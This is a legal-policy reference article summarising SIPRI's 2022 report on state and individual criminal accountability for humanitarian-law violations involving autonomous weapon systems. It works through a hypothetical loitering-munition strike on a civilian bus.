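# SIPRI's 2022 report on accountability for humanitarian-law violations involving autonomous weapons

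## What did SIPRI's report ask, and why?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) can identify targets, select among them and apply force without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments agree that people must stay responsible for what such weapons do, because a machine cannot be tried. They have said much less about how that responsibility would work after an unlawful strike. In October 2022 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published a legal analysis of this problem, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In it, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) ask under which rules a state or a person would answer for a violation of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, when an AWS was involved.

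According to the report, existing law already applies to violations involving autonomous weapons, through two frameworks. Under state responsibility, a state answers for breaches of its international obligations. Under individual criminal responsibility, a court can punish a person for a war crime. But in practice it may be hard to tell whether a violation took place, examine it and attribute it to anyone.

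Bo and colleagues give four reasons why it could be hard to hold people accountable for violations involving autonomous weapons. States disagree about what international humanitarian law demands of the people who build and use these weapons. The weapons can behave unpredictably. Many people share in the decisions about them. Opaque software may also hide evidence from investigators, although digital logs might preserve some evidence that would otherwise be lost. Bo and colleagues do not conclude that nobody would be held accountable for a violation. Most of the legal disputes they describe are older than autonomous weapons, but they argue that these weapons make the disputes harder to leave unresolved.

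### What makes these weapons legally awkward

Before an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is used, people give it a target profile, a general description of what it should attack, in terms its sensors and software can recognise. Once someone activates it, it strikes when something in its surroundings fits the profile. Unlike a soldier who picks a target and pulls the trigger, the user of an AWS leaves the environment to trigger the attack, perhaps long after the user's final decision. A human operator may supervise the weapon and be able to override it, but by default it needs no human input to attack. This is militarily useful because the weapon can react fast, and some types can operate where communications are cut.

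The person who activates the weapon is also only one of those who shaped the attack. Bo and colleagues stress that the parameters for finding and engaging targets take shape from the design stage through to activation, and that engineers, planners and commanders may each help set them. The user may not know what or whom the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when. Boulanin put this more bluntly in a 2020 SIPRI news item about an earlier study with the International Committee of the Red Cross: "the user does not know or choose the specific target".

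In 2022 states had no agreed definition of these weapons, and the definition above is the report's working version. It leaves out the word "lethal", which diplomats usually attach, because the word describes a weapon's use and effects rather than its design. An AWS can also wound people or damage property without killing anyone. States have since moved close to the same definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, provisionally describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The draft keeps "lethal" but also covers uses that only injure people or damage objects. A system can still fit the description if a human set its target parameters, which matters here because preset parameters cause much of the legal trouble.

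IHL governs attacks mainly through three principles, which Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out and which also bind all states as custom:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack that they can expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
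- **Precautions in attack:** armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing what is feasible to verify a target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

All of this requires judgement about particular people and objects in particular circumstances. The user of an AWS has to make at least part of that judgement in advance, about a class of objects, based on assumptions about what the area will look like when the weapon strikes. Those assumptions can be wrong, for example if a road that was empty at launch is full of traffic an hour later.

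How far this separates AWS from older weapons is debatable. The GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records a view that human judgement must come reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. Some delegations replied, in effect, that many weapons already in service cannot be supervised in real time, and that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. The difference is therefore partly one of degree, but with an AWS the specific target may be chosen after that point.

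### What the Geneva talks had left open

States have discussed autonomous weapon systems (AWS) since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms. Since 2017 the talks have been led by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all parties and works by consensus. In 2019 the group affirmed eleven guiding principles. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across a weapon's life cycle. Principle (d) calls for accountability for developing, deploying and using any new weapon system, in accordance with international law, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.

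The principles give little guidance on how to do any of this. Article 36 (2019), a British advocacy organization named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, welcomed the group's new wording on human–machine interaction, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Delegations had agreed on principle (b), but according to the chair's summary for 2019, they held "divergent views" on whether autonomy could lead to an accountability gap, in which a violation occurs and no state or person can be held responsible.

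The debate had advanced little by the summer of 2022. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), adopted on 29 July, lists the options that delegations had proposed: binding instruments, a non-binding instrument, clarification of existing duties, a mix of prohibition and regulation, and no new legal measures. On accountability, the experts recognised in a single sentence that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including any that involve these weapons, but they did not specify what would count as such an act.

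SIPRI took part in those sessions. Bo and colleagues distinguish two sides of legal responsibility: *prescription*, which is what the law requires people to do when they develop and use a weapon, and *ascription*, which is the rules for deciding who answers once something has gone wrong. They find that the GGE had debated prescription at length without settling who must do what, when and where, and had given much less attention to ascription.

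The report examines accountability partly because doing so would help clarify what IHL requires. Whether a state has committed a wrongful act, or a person a war crime, depends on the standards that IHL sets for their conduct. Anyone who tries to assign blame for a strike therefore has to say what the commander should have known and checked beforehand, which makes it hard to leave that duty vague. This is a good reason to study accountability. However, looking back can expose a disagreement about what the law requires without resolving it, and the report's first recommendation is that states deliberate further on that question.

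The project also grew out of earlier work at SIPRI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021) concluded that complying with IHL requires three abilities: to reliably foresee a weapon's effects, to administer its operation within the rules on attacks, and to trace what it did back to the relevant people. It also included a chapter on the two responsibility frameworks. The 2022 report examines the third ability at length.

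### Two frameworks of different reach

The two frameworks cover different ranges of violations, and Bo and colleagues use a diagram to show how they relate. The widest category is the internationally wrongful act, meaning a violation of any rule of international law that applies to a state, where the violation is attributable to that state. This category includes all violations of IHL, of which only the serious ones are war crimes. War crimes are also international crimes, along with genocide, crimes against humanity and aggression. Some war crimes, such as wilfully attacking the civilian population, are "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I. Others, such as destroying property without military necessity, are serious violations but not grave breaches.

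Every war crime is thus a violation of IHL, but many violations are not war crimes. For example, Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A party that skips the check violates IHL, but a court could not convict an official of a war crime for that omission alone. A single unlawful attack, however, can engage both state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility. The diagram shows these relationships from the state's perspective, so it leaves out cases such as a rebel group member who commits a war crime for which no state is responsible.

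Four questions run through the analysis:

1. What act, or failure to act, in the development or use of an AWS would make a state responsible, a person guilty of a war crime, or both?
2. Whose conduct could have that effect?
3. What intent, knowledge, behaviour and care does the law expect of developers, planners, commanders and operators?
4. How could investigators trace a violation back to a particular state or person in practice?

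### How the authors worked, and what they left out

Three researchers with different backgrounds wrote the report. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, had just finished a four-year research project in Geneva on autonomous weapons and war crimes. Laura Bruun had monitored reports of civilian casualties from US and Russian air strikes in Syria and Iraq for Airwars, a London organisation. Vincent Boulanin, who trained as a political scientist, led SIPRI's research on emerging military technology.

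The one-year project combined desk research, background interviews between December 2021 and April 2022, and an online workshop on 8–10 February 2022 for legal experts from universities, international organisations and governments. The workshop and interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Government lawyers may well speak more freely on those terms, but the report often credits a position only to "state representatives", so readers cannot tell whether it belongs to one government or several, or whether any of them is building autonomous weapons. The report does name states that had put their views on the record in Geneva.

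The report also drew on a fairly small group of experts. The acknowledgements list seventeen contributors to the February discussions and seven interviewees, with one name on both lists. Several of these experts, including the law professors Rebecca Crootof and Paola Gaeta, also wrote works cited in the footnotes, and Crootof and Gaeta both commented on the text. Agreement between the workshop and the literature therefore does not always come from independent sources. This matters little because the report mainly aims to map disagreements rather than measure how widely lawyers hold each view.

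The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the project, as they had for its 2021 predecessor. All three governments take part in the CCW talks and backed proposals there in 2022. The Netherlands and Sweden joined one group's working paper, and Switzerland joined another's. The authors state that the views are their own and do not represent those of the funders.

Bo and colleagues exclude corporate responsibility, including whether victims could sue a manufacturer, and domestic laws on administrative offences from the study, though they call both critical and worth separate treatment. They cover the accountability process only as far as the investigation, not prosecutions or other legal proceedings against a person or a state. Within international law, they concentrate on IHL and say little about human rights law or the rules on when states may resort to force.

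### A hypothetical case

The report illustrates its points with short scenarios but does not follow any one strike through all the relevant law. The following case does. It is hypothetical and was written for this reference, not by SIPRI.

During an armed conflict, a commander launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The drone is programmed to recognise armoured vehicles, and the commander assigns it an area to search for two hours. Within that time, without further human input, it destroys a civilian bus.

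## When is a state responsible for harm done by an autonomous weapon?

Under the rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for harm only if it has committed an internationally wrongful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defined such acts in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as a statement of customary law, which applies to all states. An act or omission is internationally wrongful if it breaches one of the state's international obligations and is attributable to the state.

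A state that has committed such an act must stop it if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation for the injury it caused.

The articles themselves require neither fault nor damage, so a state can be responsible even if nobody intended harm and nobody was hurt, unless the obligation it broke requires fault or damage. Whether a state is responsible for a mistaken strike by an AWS therefore depends on whether a mistake can break the IHL rule in question.

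Bo and colleagues sort the relevant rules into two groups. Fundamental obligations directly restrict weapons and attacks. They include the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and bans on certain kinds of weapon. Facilitative obligations require a state to take steps, often in peacetime, so that its forces can comply with the fundamental ones. These steps include reviewing new weapons, providing legal advisers and training troops.

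### Can a mistaken attack break the law?

Additional Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". On one reading, civilians are the object of an attack only if the attacker means to attack civilians, so an attack in which an autonomous weapon mistakes them for soldiers does not violate the principle of distinction. On the other reading, the attacker's state of mind is irrelevant. Bo and colleagues don't choose between these views, but they add that a commander who is reckless or indifferent about whether a target is civilian could still violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because its wording doesn't limit it to deliberate ones.

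Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that an honest and reasonable mistake, made after the attacker has taken all feasible precautions, is not a violation. Her main evidence is a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies that have ruled on state responsibility for violations of IHL. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no sign that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London likewise described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". In official documents, Israel, New Zealand and the United States also judge commanders by their intent, or by what they honestly believed at the time.

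She calls this support modest, which seems right. The commission limited itself to serious violations, and the High Court arguably did not need its remark to decide the case, which concerned arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The scholars who disagree also have a good textual argument. Additional Protocol I mentions intent when it lists grave breaches, which suggests that the basic rule does not require it. Compensation practice doesn't support either side much, because states make voluntary payments both for accidents and for what look like clear violations, such as the 2015 US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

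Pacholska tests her view on an imagined military base with an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack approach the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed its warnings. The system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, the sentries wrongly confirm the threat, and the commander orders the system to fire. Pacholska finds no violation in this case, provided that no other precaution was feasible. If the system fires without this check, she finds a breach of both distinction and precautions, because the state's forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

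In her scenario, a human check is easy because the sentries are there. With a weapon that operates far away and out of contact, nobody may be able to check a target after launch. It would be odd if a state could escape the duty to verify targets by choosing a weapon that makes verification impossible. The duty of precaution partly addresses this problem because it also covers the choice of weapon, but the dispute is then about that earlier choice and what the commander should have known when making it.

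Proportionality also depends on the harm an attacker can expect before a strike, so a strike that kills far more civilians than anyone could have expected does not violate it. Bo and colleagues find no settled answer on how far ahead the user of an autonomous weapon can validly assess proportionality, how much of the assessment can rest on technical indicators, or how to judge errors in it.

Responsibility therefore depends heavily on the standard of care. Some experts judge conduct by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, but scholars still debate that standard. A commander can arguably rely more on sensors to recognise a target that is military by nature, such as a military base, than one that is military only because of its current use, such as a bridge. It is also unclear when the duty of constant care begins. Because it covers military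 operations generally, not only attacks, some lawyers conclude that it already applies when the weapon is programmed.

### How unreliable is too unreliable?

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful however carefully it is used, if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. Experts disagree about whether AWS fall into this category. Bo and colleagues list several factors that could be assessed, including the warhead, the precision of the target profile, and how reliable and foreseeable the system's behaviour is, but none has an agreed threshold. They ask, for example, whether an AWS that fails to identify the target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and whether human performance should be the benchmark. They suggest that such questions arguably need to be answered case by case, by comparison with similar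 weapons.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a sensor recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. In a desert with ten armoured vehicles and two civilian cars, about 1 per cent of the vehicles it flags would be civilian. On a highway with the same ten armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, about half would be. The error rates are the same in both places, but using the weapon on the highway looks indefensible. The phrase "fails to identify the target" could also mean either overlooking a tank, which doesn't endanger civilians, or mistaking a bus for a tank, which does.

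A low failure rate would not settle the matter either, because a system that rarely fails may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. IHL requires users to foresee a weapon's effects well enough to limit them, but does not specify how much technical knowledge that takes.

### When is a malfunction a violation?

In the Geneva talks, states have taken different positions on harm caused by malfunctions. In a 2021 working paper, the United States wrote that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states "remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm" caused by the autonomous weapon systems they use, including when the cause is a malfunction or another unexpected outcome.

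The American and Swiss governments could agree that a state is responsible for a malfunction it should have prevented. The American phrase "as such" leaves room for a violation if, for example, the commander had ignored known faults. The Swiss sentence concerns "unlawful acts", so it does not clearly make every malfunction unlawful. It remains open whether a state is responsible when everyone took proper care and the weapon failed anyway.

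Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, an event beyond the state's control that excuses otherwise wrongful conduct. She distinguishes this from a design flaw, which the state could have caught in its legal review. The distinction is hard to make for software, because a recognition system can work exactly as its developers built it and still mistake a bus for a tank.

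Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers could list possible failures during development and classify each one, for example as an accident or an error, although they expect this to become harder as systems become more complex and less predictable. Such a list would help investigators, but a state that draws up its own list has an interest in defining "accident" broadly. The war in Yemen gives some reason for concern, because UN experts found that the Saudi-led coalition's investigators frequently blamed "technical error" for civilian losses, with no apparent change in the coalition's procedures.

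### Duties that apply before any attack

A state can also breach IHL long before it uses a weapon, by neglecting its facilitative obligations. Each of these becomes less clear when the weapon is autonomous:

- **Legal review.** There are few if any agreed standards for the weapon reviews that Additional Protocol I requires. A system that keeps learning may need repeated or even continuous review. States outside the protocol, such as the United States, have no treaty duty to conduct reviews, and Bo and colleagues do not count the duty as custom.
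- **Legal advisers.** States must make advisers available to their forces "when necessary". Since people make some targeting decisions while programming an AWS, advisers may need to be present at that stage and to understand the technology.
- **Training.** States must teach IHL to their armed forces, but it is unclear whether this includes technical training on a particular weapon.

Outsiders would struggle to prove that a state had failed in these duties. Most are obligations of conduct, which require a state to make every reasonable effort but not to achieve a particular result. Some require due diligence, the care reasonably expected of a state in its circumstances, and the content of that standard is disputed. No body monitors compliance, and a state need not publish its weapon reviews, even when it concludes that a weapon is illegal.

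States also seldom raise such failures by themselves, because a skipped review or a poor training course rarely injures another state. The 2001 articles allow uninjured states to invoke breaches of some obligations that protect a collective interest, but in practice states tend to raise a failure only once it is connected with an unlawful attack.

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin sees more potential in these early duties. She argues that states must build their legal obligations into military AI while designing, training and testing it, and must halt or redesign a system that cannot be made to comply. A state that buys a system must seek information from the supplier and test the product, and commercial secrecy does not excuse a failure to do so. Her account makes the duties more specific but does not solve the problem of proof.

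A court might be able to reduce that problem by shifting the burden of proof. In its 2022 judgment on reparations owed by Uganda to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice treated that burden as flexible. Abraham explains in *Frameworks for Accountability* that the court allowed it to shift to whichever party is better placed to establish a fact. If a dispute reaches a court, a state that holds the only copy of a weapon review would seem to be that party.

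### Whose conduct counts as the state's?

Soldiers, commanders and ministry officials are organs of the state, so their official conduct is attributable to it even when they exceed their authority. Some lawyers think that IHL requires one commander to make all the necessary judgements about using an AWS, while others think that the chain of command can share them. This disagreement has little effect on attribution, since everyone in the chain belongs to the same state. But someone still has to find where a duty went unfulfilled, and Bo and colleagues expect that to be difficult.

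The SIPRI report also leaves open whether the machine's part in an attack could weaken the link to the state, since the law attributes only human conduct to states. Boutin, who took part in SIPRI's expert discussions, argues that an operator who formally supervises a system but has no real ability to influence it may contribute too little to serve as the basis for attribution. For example, the operator of an air-defence system in automatic mode has only moments to intervene and little idea of the wider situation. In such cases, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system and the choice of its parameters. Since somebody always makes those earlier decisions, she concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

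Pacholska reaches the same result as Boutin for current weapons, but for different reasons. Boutin looks for a causal link between the human decision and the breach, while Pacholska holds that attribution does not depend on causation. They also disagree about hypothetical future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation. Pacholska proposes that the law could develop to treat such a weapon as an agent of the state, so that the state could be responsible without a commander having to take the blame for a machine nobody fully understood. Boutin considers a similar approach but finds it problematic because it implies that machines can be independent agents in law.

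Both articles give good reason to think that attribution will rarely be the main obstacle to holding a state responsible when its own forces use an AWS, but neither shows that the state will always be responsible. Boutin's conclusion concerns attribution, and she largely sets aside which rules an attack would break. Pacholska finds a responsibility gap, but she argues that it comes from how IHL treats honest mistakes and would exist with or without AI.

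Private developers are a different matter, because a company's conduct is not normally the state's. Bo and colleagues describe three routes by which a developer's work could still lead to state responsibility:

1. The developer acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The developer's conduct then counts as the state's.
2. The state fails to review the weapon properly, and answers for that failure.
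3. The state fails to exercise due diligence in preventing violations by private actors, for example by not regulating them, and again answers for its own omission.

A state may also bear responsibility for supplying an AWS that another state uses unlawfully. Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions obliges states to "ensure respect" for the conventions. On a broad reading, this duty extends to the conduct of other states, so a government that supplied an AWS knowing that the recipient would use it for violations could be in breach whatever its own intentions. A narrower reading limits the duty to a state's own forces and others under its authority. Article 16 of the 2001 articles makes a state responsible for knowingly aiding another's wrongful act, but lawyers disagree about whether the supplier must also have intended to help. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must refuse transfers when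 they know that the weapons would be used for war crimes, and must otherwise assess the risk.

Knowledge will often be difficult to establish, since a supplier can say that it expected lawful use. But in an example from Boutin, a state that provides AI targeting support to another state can no longer plead ignorance once it learns of recurrent targeting mistakes.

### Two versions of the bus strike

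In the hypothetical strike on the civilian bus, the state's responsibility depends largely on whether the strike breached humanitarian law. The strike is easy to attribute to the state because a commander in its armed forces launched the loitering munition.

Suppose first that the state is a party to Additional Protocol I and skipped the legal review, and that nobody tested the recognition software on large civilian vehicles. The state had already breached its duty of review when the commander launched the weapon, and this would be true even if the munition had hit a tank. But a state must repair only the injury that its wrongful act caused, so to obtain reparation for the bus, the victims' government would need to show that a proper review would have exposed the flaw or kept the weapon away from roads. The missing review also weakens any claim that the state took feasible precautions when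 it chose this weapon. That argument could also be made against a state outside the protocol, although it depends on how long before an attack the duty of precaution begins.

Suppose instead that the state reviewed the weapon and tested it thoroughly, and that the commander had good reason to expect only military traffic. A sensor fault that no test had revealed made the bus register as an armoured vehicle. If the rule of distinction covers only deliberate attacks on civilians, or if it excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, the state has not breached it. The state has not breached the rule of proportionality either, because nobody expected excessive civilian harm, and the commander took the feasible precautions. The state has breached distinction only if the rule applies regardless of the attacker's state of mind, and it could then plead force majeure. On most readings of the law, the state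 would not be responsible.

This result depends heavily on the word "unforeseeable". Bo and colleagues cite "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will inevitably have accidents over a long enough period. A state may know that some fault will eventually occur even if it cannot foresee the particular fault. The victims' government could argue that the state accepted that risk by letting a weapon search for two hours in a place where a bus might appear. Under the 2001 articles, a state that has assumed the risk of an event cannot plead force majeure for it. But this argument helps only if there was a breach, and IHL permits attacks that carry some risk to civilians.

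### Should states pay without a violation?

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argued that AWS could sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner "without any individual acting intentionally or recklessly", leaving nobody criminally liable. Crootof (2022), an article with the same main title, widens the argument beyond autonomous weapons. She points out that no one owes civilians anything for lawful but unintended harm in war, however severe, and proposes an international regime under which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. The family of a passenger on the bus could then receive compensation even if the sensor fault was a pure accident. States would also have a financial reason, which they mostly lack today, to make their weapons safer than the law requires.

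Such a regime would need new law. Boutin says the same of strict liability for military AI, which would apply even to those who took proper care, and suggests that states could debate it within the CCW. One precedent is space law, where, as Pacholska notes, states are already liable under treaty for damage that their space objects cause to other states. But satellites rarely cause damage, while wars routinely harm civilians, so states would be agreeing to pay far more compensation.

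In a 2023 reply to Crootof, Abraham objects to her proposal on principle. He argues that it borrows too directly from domestic tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs, and blurs the line between harms that the law of war permits and wrongs that it forbids. He thinks a state should owe reparations only when it has broken the law of war, and only to other states. This keeps the idea of a violation clear, but it does not address Crootof's point about incentives. The bus passengers' families would also have to rely on their own government to bring a claim, and they would have no right to compensation if the strike was a lawful accident.

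## Who could be convicted of a war crime involving an autonomous weapon?

A court may also try the individuals behind the strike, whatever the state owes the families of the bus passengers. Prosecutors would have to prove more than a violation of IHL. A war crime has a material element (the forbidden conduct and any result the law requires) and a mental element (the accused person's state of mind). The accused must also have taken part in a way the law recognises, such as committing, ordering or assisting the crime. When Bo (2025) reviewed the problem in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AWS or another AI targeting system, so lawyers have to reason from cases about older weapons.

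### Was there a forbidden attack?

Two treaties define the relevant crimes differently. Under Additional Protocol I, wilfully attacking civilians is a grave breach only if the attack causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians even if nobody is hurt. If the munition dived at a full bus and missed, only the Rome Statute crime would be complete.

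A prosecutor relying on the protocol must therefore prove that the attack caused the casualties. Bo and colleagues expect this to be harder with an AWS because it may be unclear how the system reached its decision. The difficulty seems modest in the bus attack, where opaque software makes it hard to explain why the munition struck the bus, but it is clear what killed the passengers. Causation becomes a serious problem when the accused is further removed from the attack, as a programmer would be.

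Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the user performs the forbidden act by launching the attack, even when software picks the target. She treats the target's civilian status as a circumstance of the attack, so the user has still carried out the act if the weapon fails, just as with an ordinary missile that goes astray. She relies partly on the Elements of Crimes, a document the ICC applies alongside its statute. It lists directing an attack and the civilian status of its object as separate requirements, which would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at". Bo cites this essay for the view that it is unclear whether the user performs the act, but Gaeta raises that doubt in order to answer it. Her answer is convincing for the commander who launched the munition, and the remaining question is what that commander knew and intended.

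Indiscriminate attacks, the violation that lawyers most expect from these weapons, fit neither treaty well. Bo (2022) argues in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that errors in target identification are more likely to produce indiscriminate attacks than direct attacks on civilians. Both treaties criminalise disproportionate attacks, but neither defines a separate crime of attacking without distinguishing civilians from military targets. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) filled this gap by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, and the ICC did the same in its Ntaganda judgment.

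Bo finds it awkward to treat indiscriminate attacks as intentional attacks on civilians, because the attacker usually risks hitting civilians without setting out to. Gaeta doubts that the ICC's rules allow it, since the Elements of Crimes require intent about the target's civilian status as well as about the attack. She quotes an earlier article by Bo that called this "an either/or situation". The court can punish most indiscriminate attacks if "intentionally" covers at least the most serious risk-taking; otherwise, most of them fall outside the statute.

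The crime of disproportionate attack is only a partial substitute. The Rome Statute requires civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage, a higher threshold than the protocol's "excessive". The ICC's list of war crimes for civil wars also does not include disproportionate attack.

Carelessness before the launch is not a crime in itself. A commander who never checks whether buses use the road may violate the duty of precaution, but neither treaty criminalises that violation. A court could at most treat the neglect as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians. This matters more for an AWS than for a rifle because much of the care people can take comes before the weapon selects a target.

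### Does failing to stop an attack count?

Suppose that an operator is watching the munition's video feed, sees it turn towards the bus and does not abort the attack. The treaties refer to "making", "launching" and "directing" attacks, which are all positive acts. But most national legal systems accept "commission by omission", under which someone who had a duty to prevent a harm and could have done so may be guilty of causing it. *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), a summary of Bo's work by the Asser Institute, a law research centre in The Hague, compares this to failing to save a drowning person who could easily have been rescued.

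Additional Protocol I supports liability for omissions, since Article 86 requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute offers less support. Its negotiators dropped a general provision on omissions because they could not agree on the requirements, and scholars disagree about whether the ICC can convict someone for an omission without one.

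Bo suggests that the operator's duty could plausibly come from the IHL rule that attackers must suspend an attack they expect to be unlawful. One objection is that monitoring a weapon differs from carrying out an attack. The doctrine also seems to apply only to crimes that require a result, so it fits the protocol better than the statute. The operator must also have been able to intervene, which may be impossible for anyone if the munition is out of contact or dives within a second of selecting its target.

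Bo (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes that states should adopt a new treaty obligation to keep these weapons under human control, meaning that people can supervise an attack, intervene and stop it. She argues that without such control, nobody would be accountable for unlawful attacks. That seems too strong, because on Gaeta's analysis the commander who launched the munition still committed an act, and a court can examine what the commander knew at the time. Liability for omissions matters most when the launch was innocent and the danger appeared later, or when the person supervising the weapon was not the person who launched it. In those cases, a state that buys munitions without an abort function removes a possible defendant.

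### From deliberate attack to accident

The protocol requires that the accused acted "wilfully". Article 8 of the Rome Statute requires that the attack was made "intentionally", and the general rule in Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge". The table applies these terms to the commander who launched the munition, assuming the other elements are proved.

| State of mind | The commander in the bus case | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
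|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants the munition to hit a bus | Guilty | Guilty |
| Virtual certainty | Wants to destroy armour but is practically sure that a bus will be hit | Guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness or *dolus eventualis* | Foresees that a bus may be hit and launches anyway | Probably guilty, though some scholars disagree | Probably not guilty if reckless; disputed for *dolus eventualis* |
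| Negligence | Never thinks of buses, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Unforeseeable accident | Could not have expected the error | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Most of the legal argument concerns the middle row. Recklessness, in common law, means foreseeing that one's conduct may cause a forbidden result and taking that unjustified risk. *Dolus eventualis*, its civil-law counterpart, means foreseeing that the result is likely and accepting it or being indifferent to it. Lawyers have long disagreed about the boundary between them. Roughly, a commander who knows a bus may come but hopes it won't is reckless, while one who accepts that it may come has *dolus eventualis*.

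The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads "wilfully" in the protocol as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have agreed. In the Galić case, the ICTY even found it enough that the attacker "should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. Gaeta treats this as a recklessness standard, although the words sound closer to negligence.

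Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), a blog commentary, argues that the article, as the ICC applied it in the Katanga case, also excludes *dolus eventualis*. Bo describes opinion on this question as divided. Part of the dispute is whether "intentionally" in Article 8 means the same as "intent and knowledge" in Article 30. States may set a lower threshold in their own criminal law, so a national court might convict a commander whom the ICC would have to acquit.

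Even if courts read "intentionally" broadly, they might not be able to convict many people. Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, examined the crime of attacking civilians when soldiers use semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting support. According to the Asser Institute's summary of the article, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she found that *dolus eventualis* would often be missing as well, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people perceive and think. An operator who trusts the display may never consider that the vehicle could be a bus, and so would not have knowingly accepted that risk.

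Neither treaty covers negligence. In some states, negligence is enough for a conviction for certain war crimes, while other states treat such conduct as a disciplinary or administrative matter. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could apply to some conduct in war, although lawful combatants are immune from domestic prosecution for violence that complies with IHL.

Negligence may also be hard to prove. Bo and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems, and complacency, the failure to monitor their output closely enough. Confusing interfaces and opaque software add to the problem. A prosecutor has to show that a reasonably careful person would have noticed the danger, which is difficult if most trained operators would have trusted the same display. Bo cites a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to mark people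 as targets in Gaza. One source in the report described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since a human approves each strike, but the account suggests that poor checking can be normal practice in a unit. In that case, whoever set the pace may be more at fault than the operator.

Courts could also blame operators too readily. Bo draws on studies of aviation accidents in which pilots were still blamed even as automation took over more of the flying. Human operators have also been blamed for some accidents involving self-driving cars. Gaeta describes the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car, running on Autopilot, killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019. The driver had a clear duty to stay alert and could have braked. An operator overseeing a fast autonomous weapon might have the same formal duty but much less opportunity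 to fulfil it.

Crootof argues that nobody should be held criminally liable for a truly unforeseeable accident, and few would disagree about the extreme case. Bo and colleagues want states to address the harder problem of deciding which accidents people should have foreseen through testing and training. Suppose an engineer knew the software had never been tested on buses and an intelligence officer knew that buses used the road, but neither told the commander. Between them, the engineer and the officer knew enough to foresee a strike on a bus, but a court cannot convict the commander by combining what they knew.

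### When does a risk become a near-certainty?

An illustrative calculation shows how hard it can be to place a commander on this scale. Suppose that each civilian vehicle has a 5 per cent chance of being misidentified, that errors are independent, and that the munition meets 40 civilian vehicles before any military one. The chance of at least one wrongful strike is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87, or about 87 per cent.

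If the munition meets only two civilian vehicles first, the chance is 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10 per cent.

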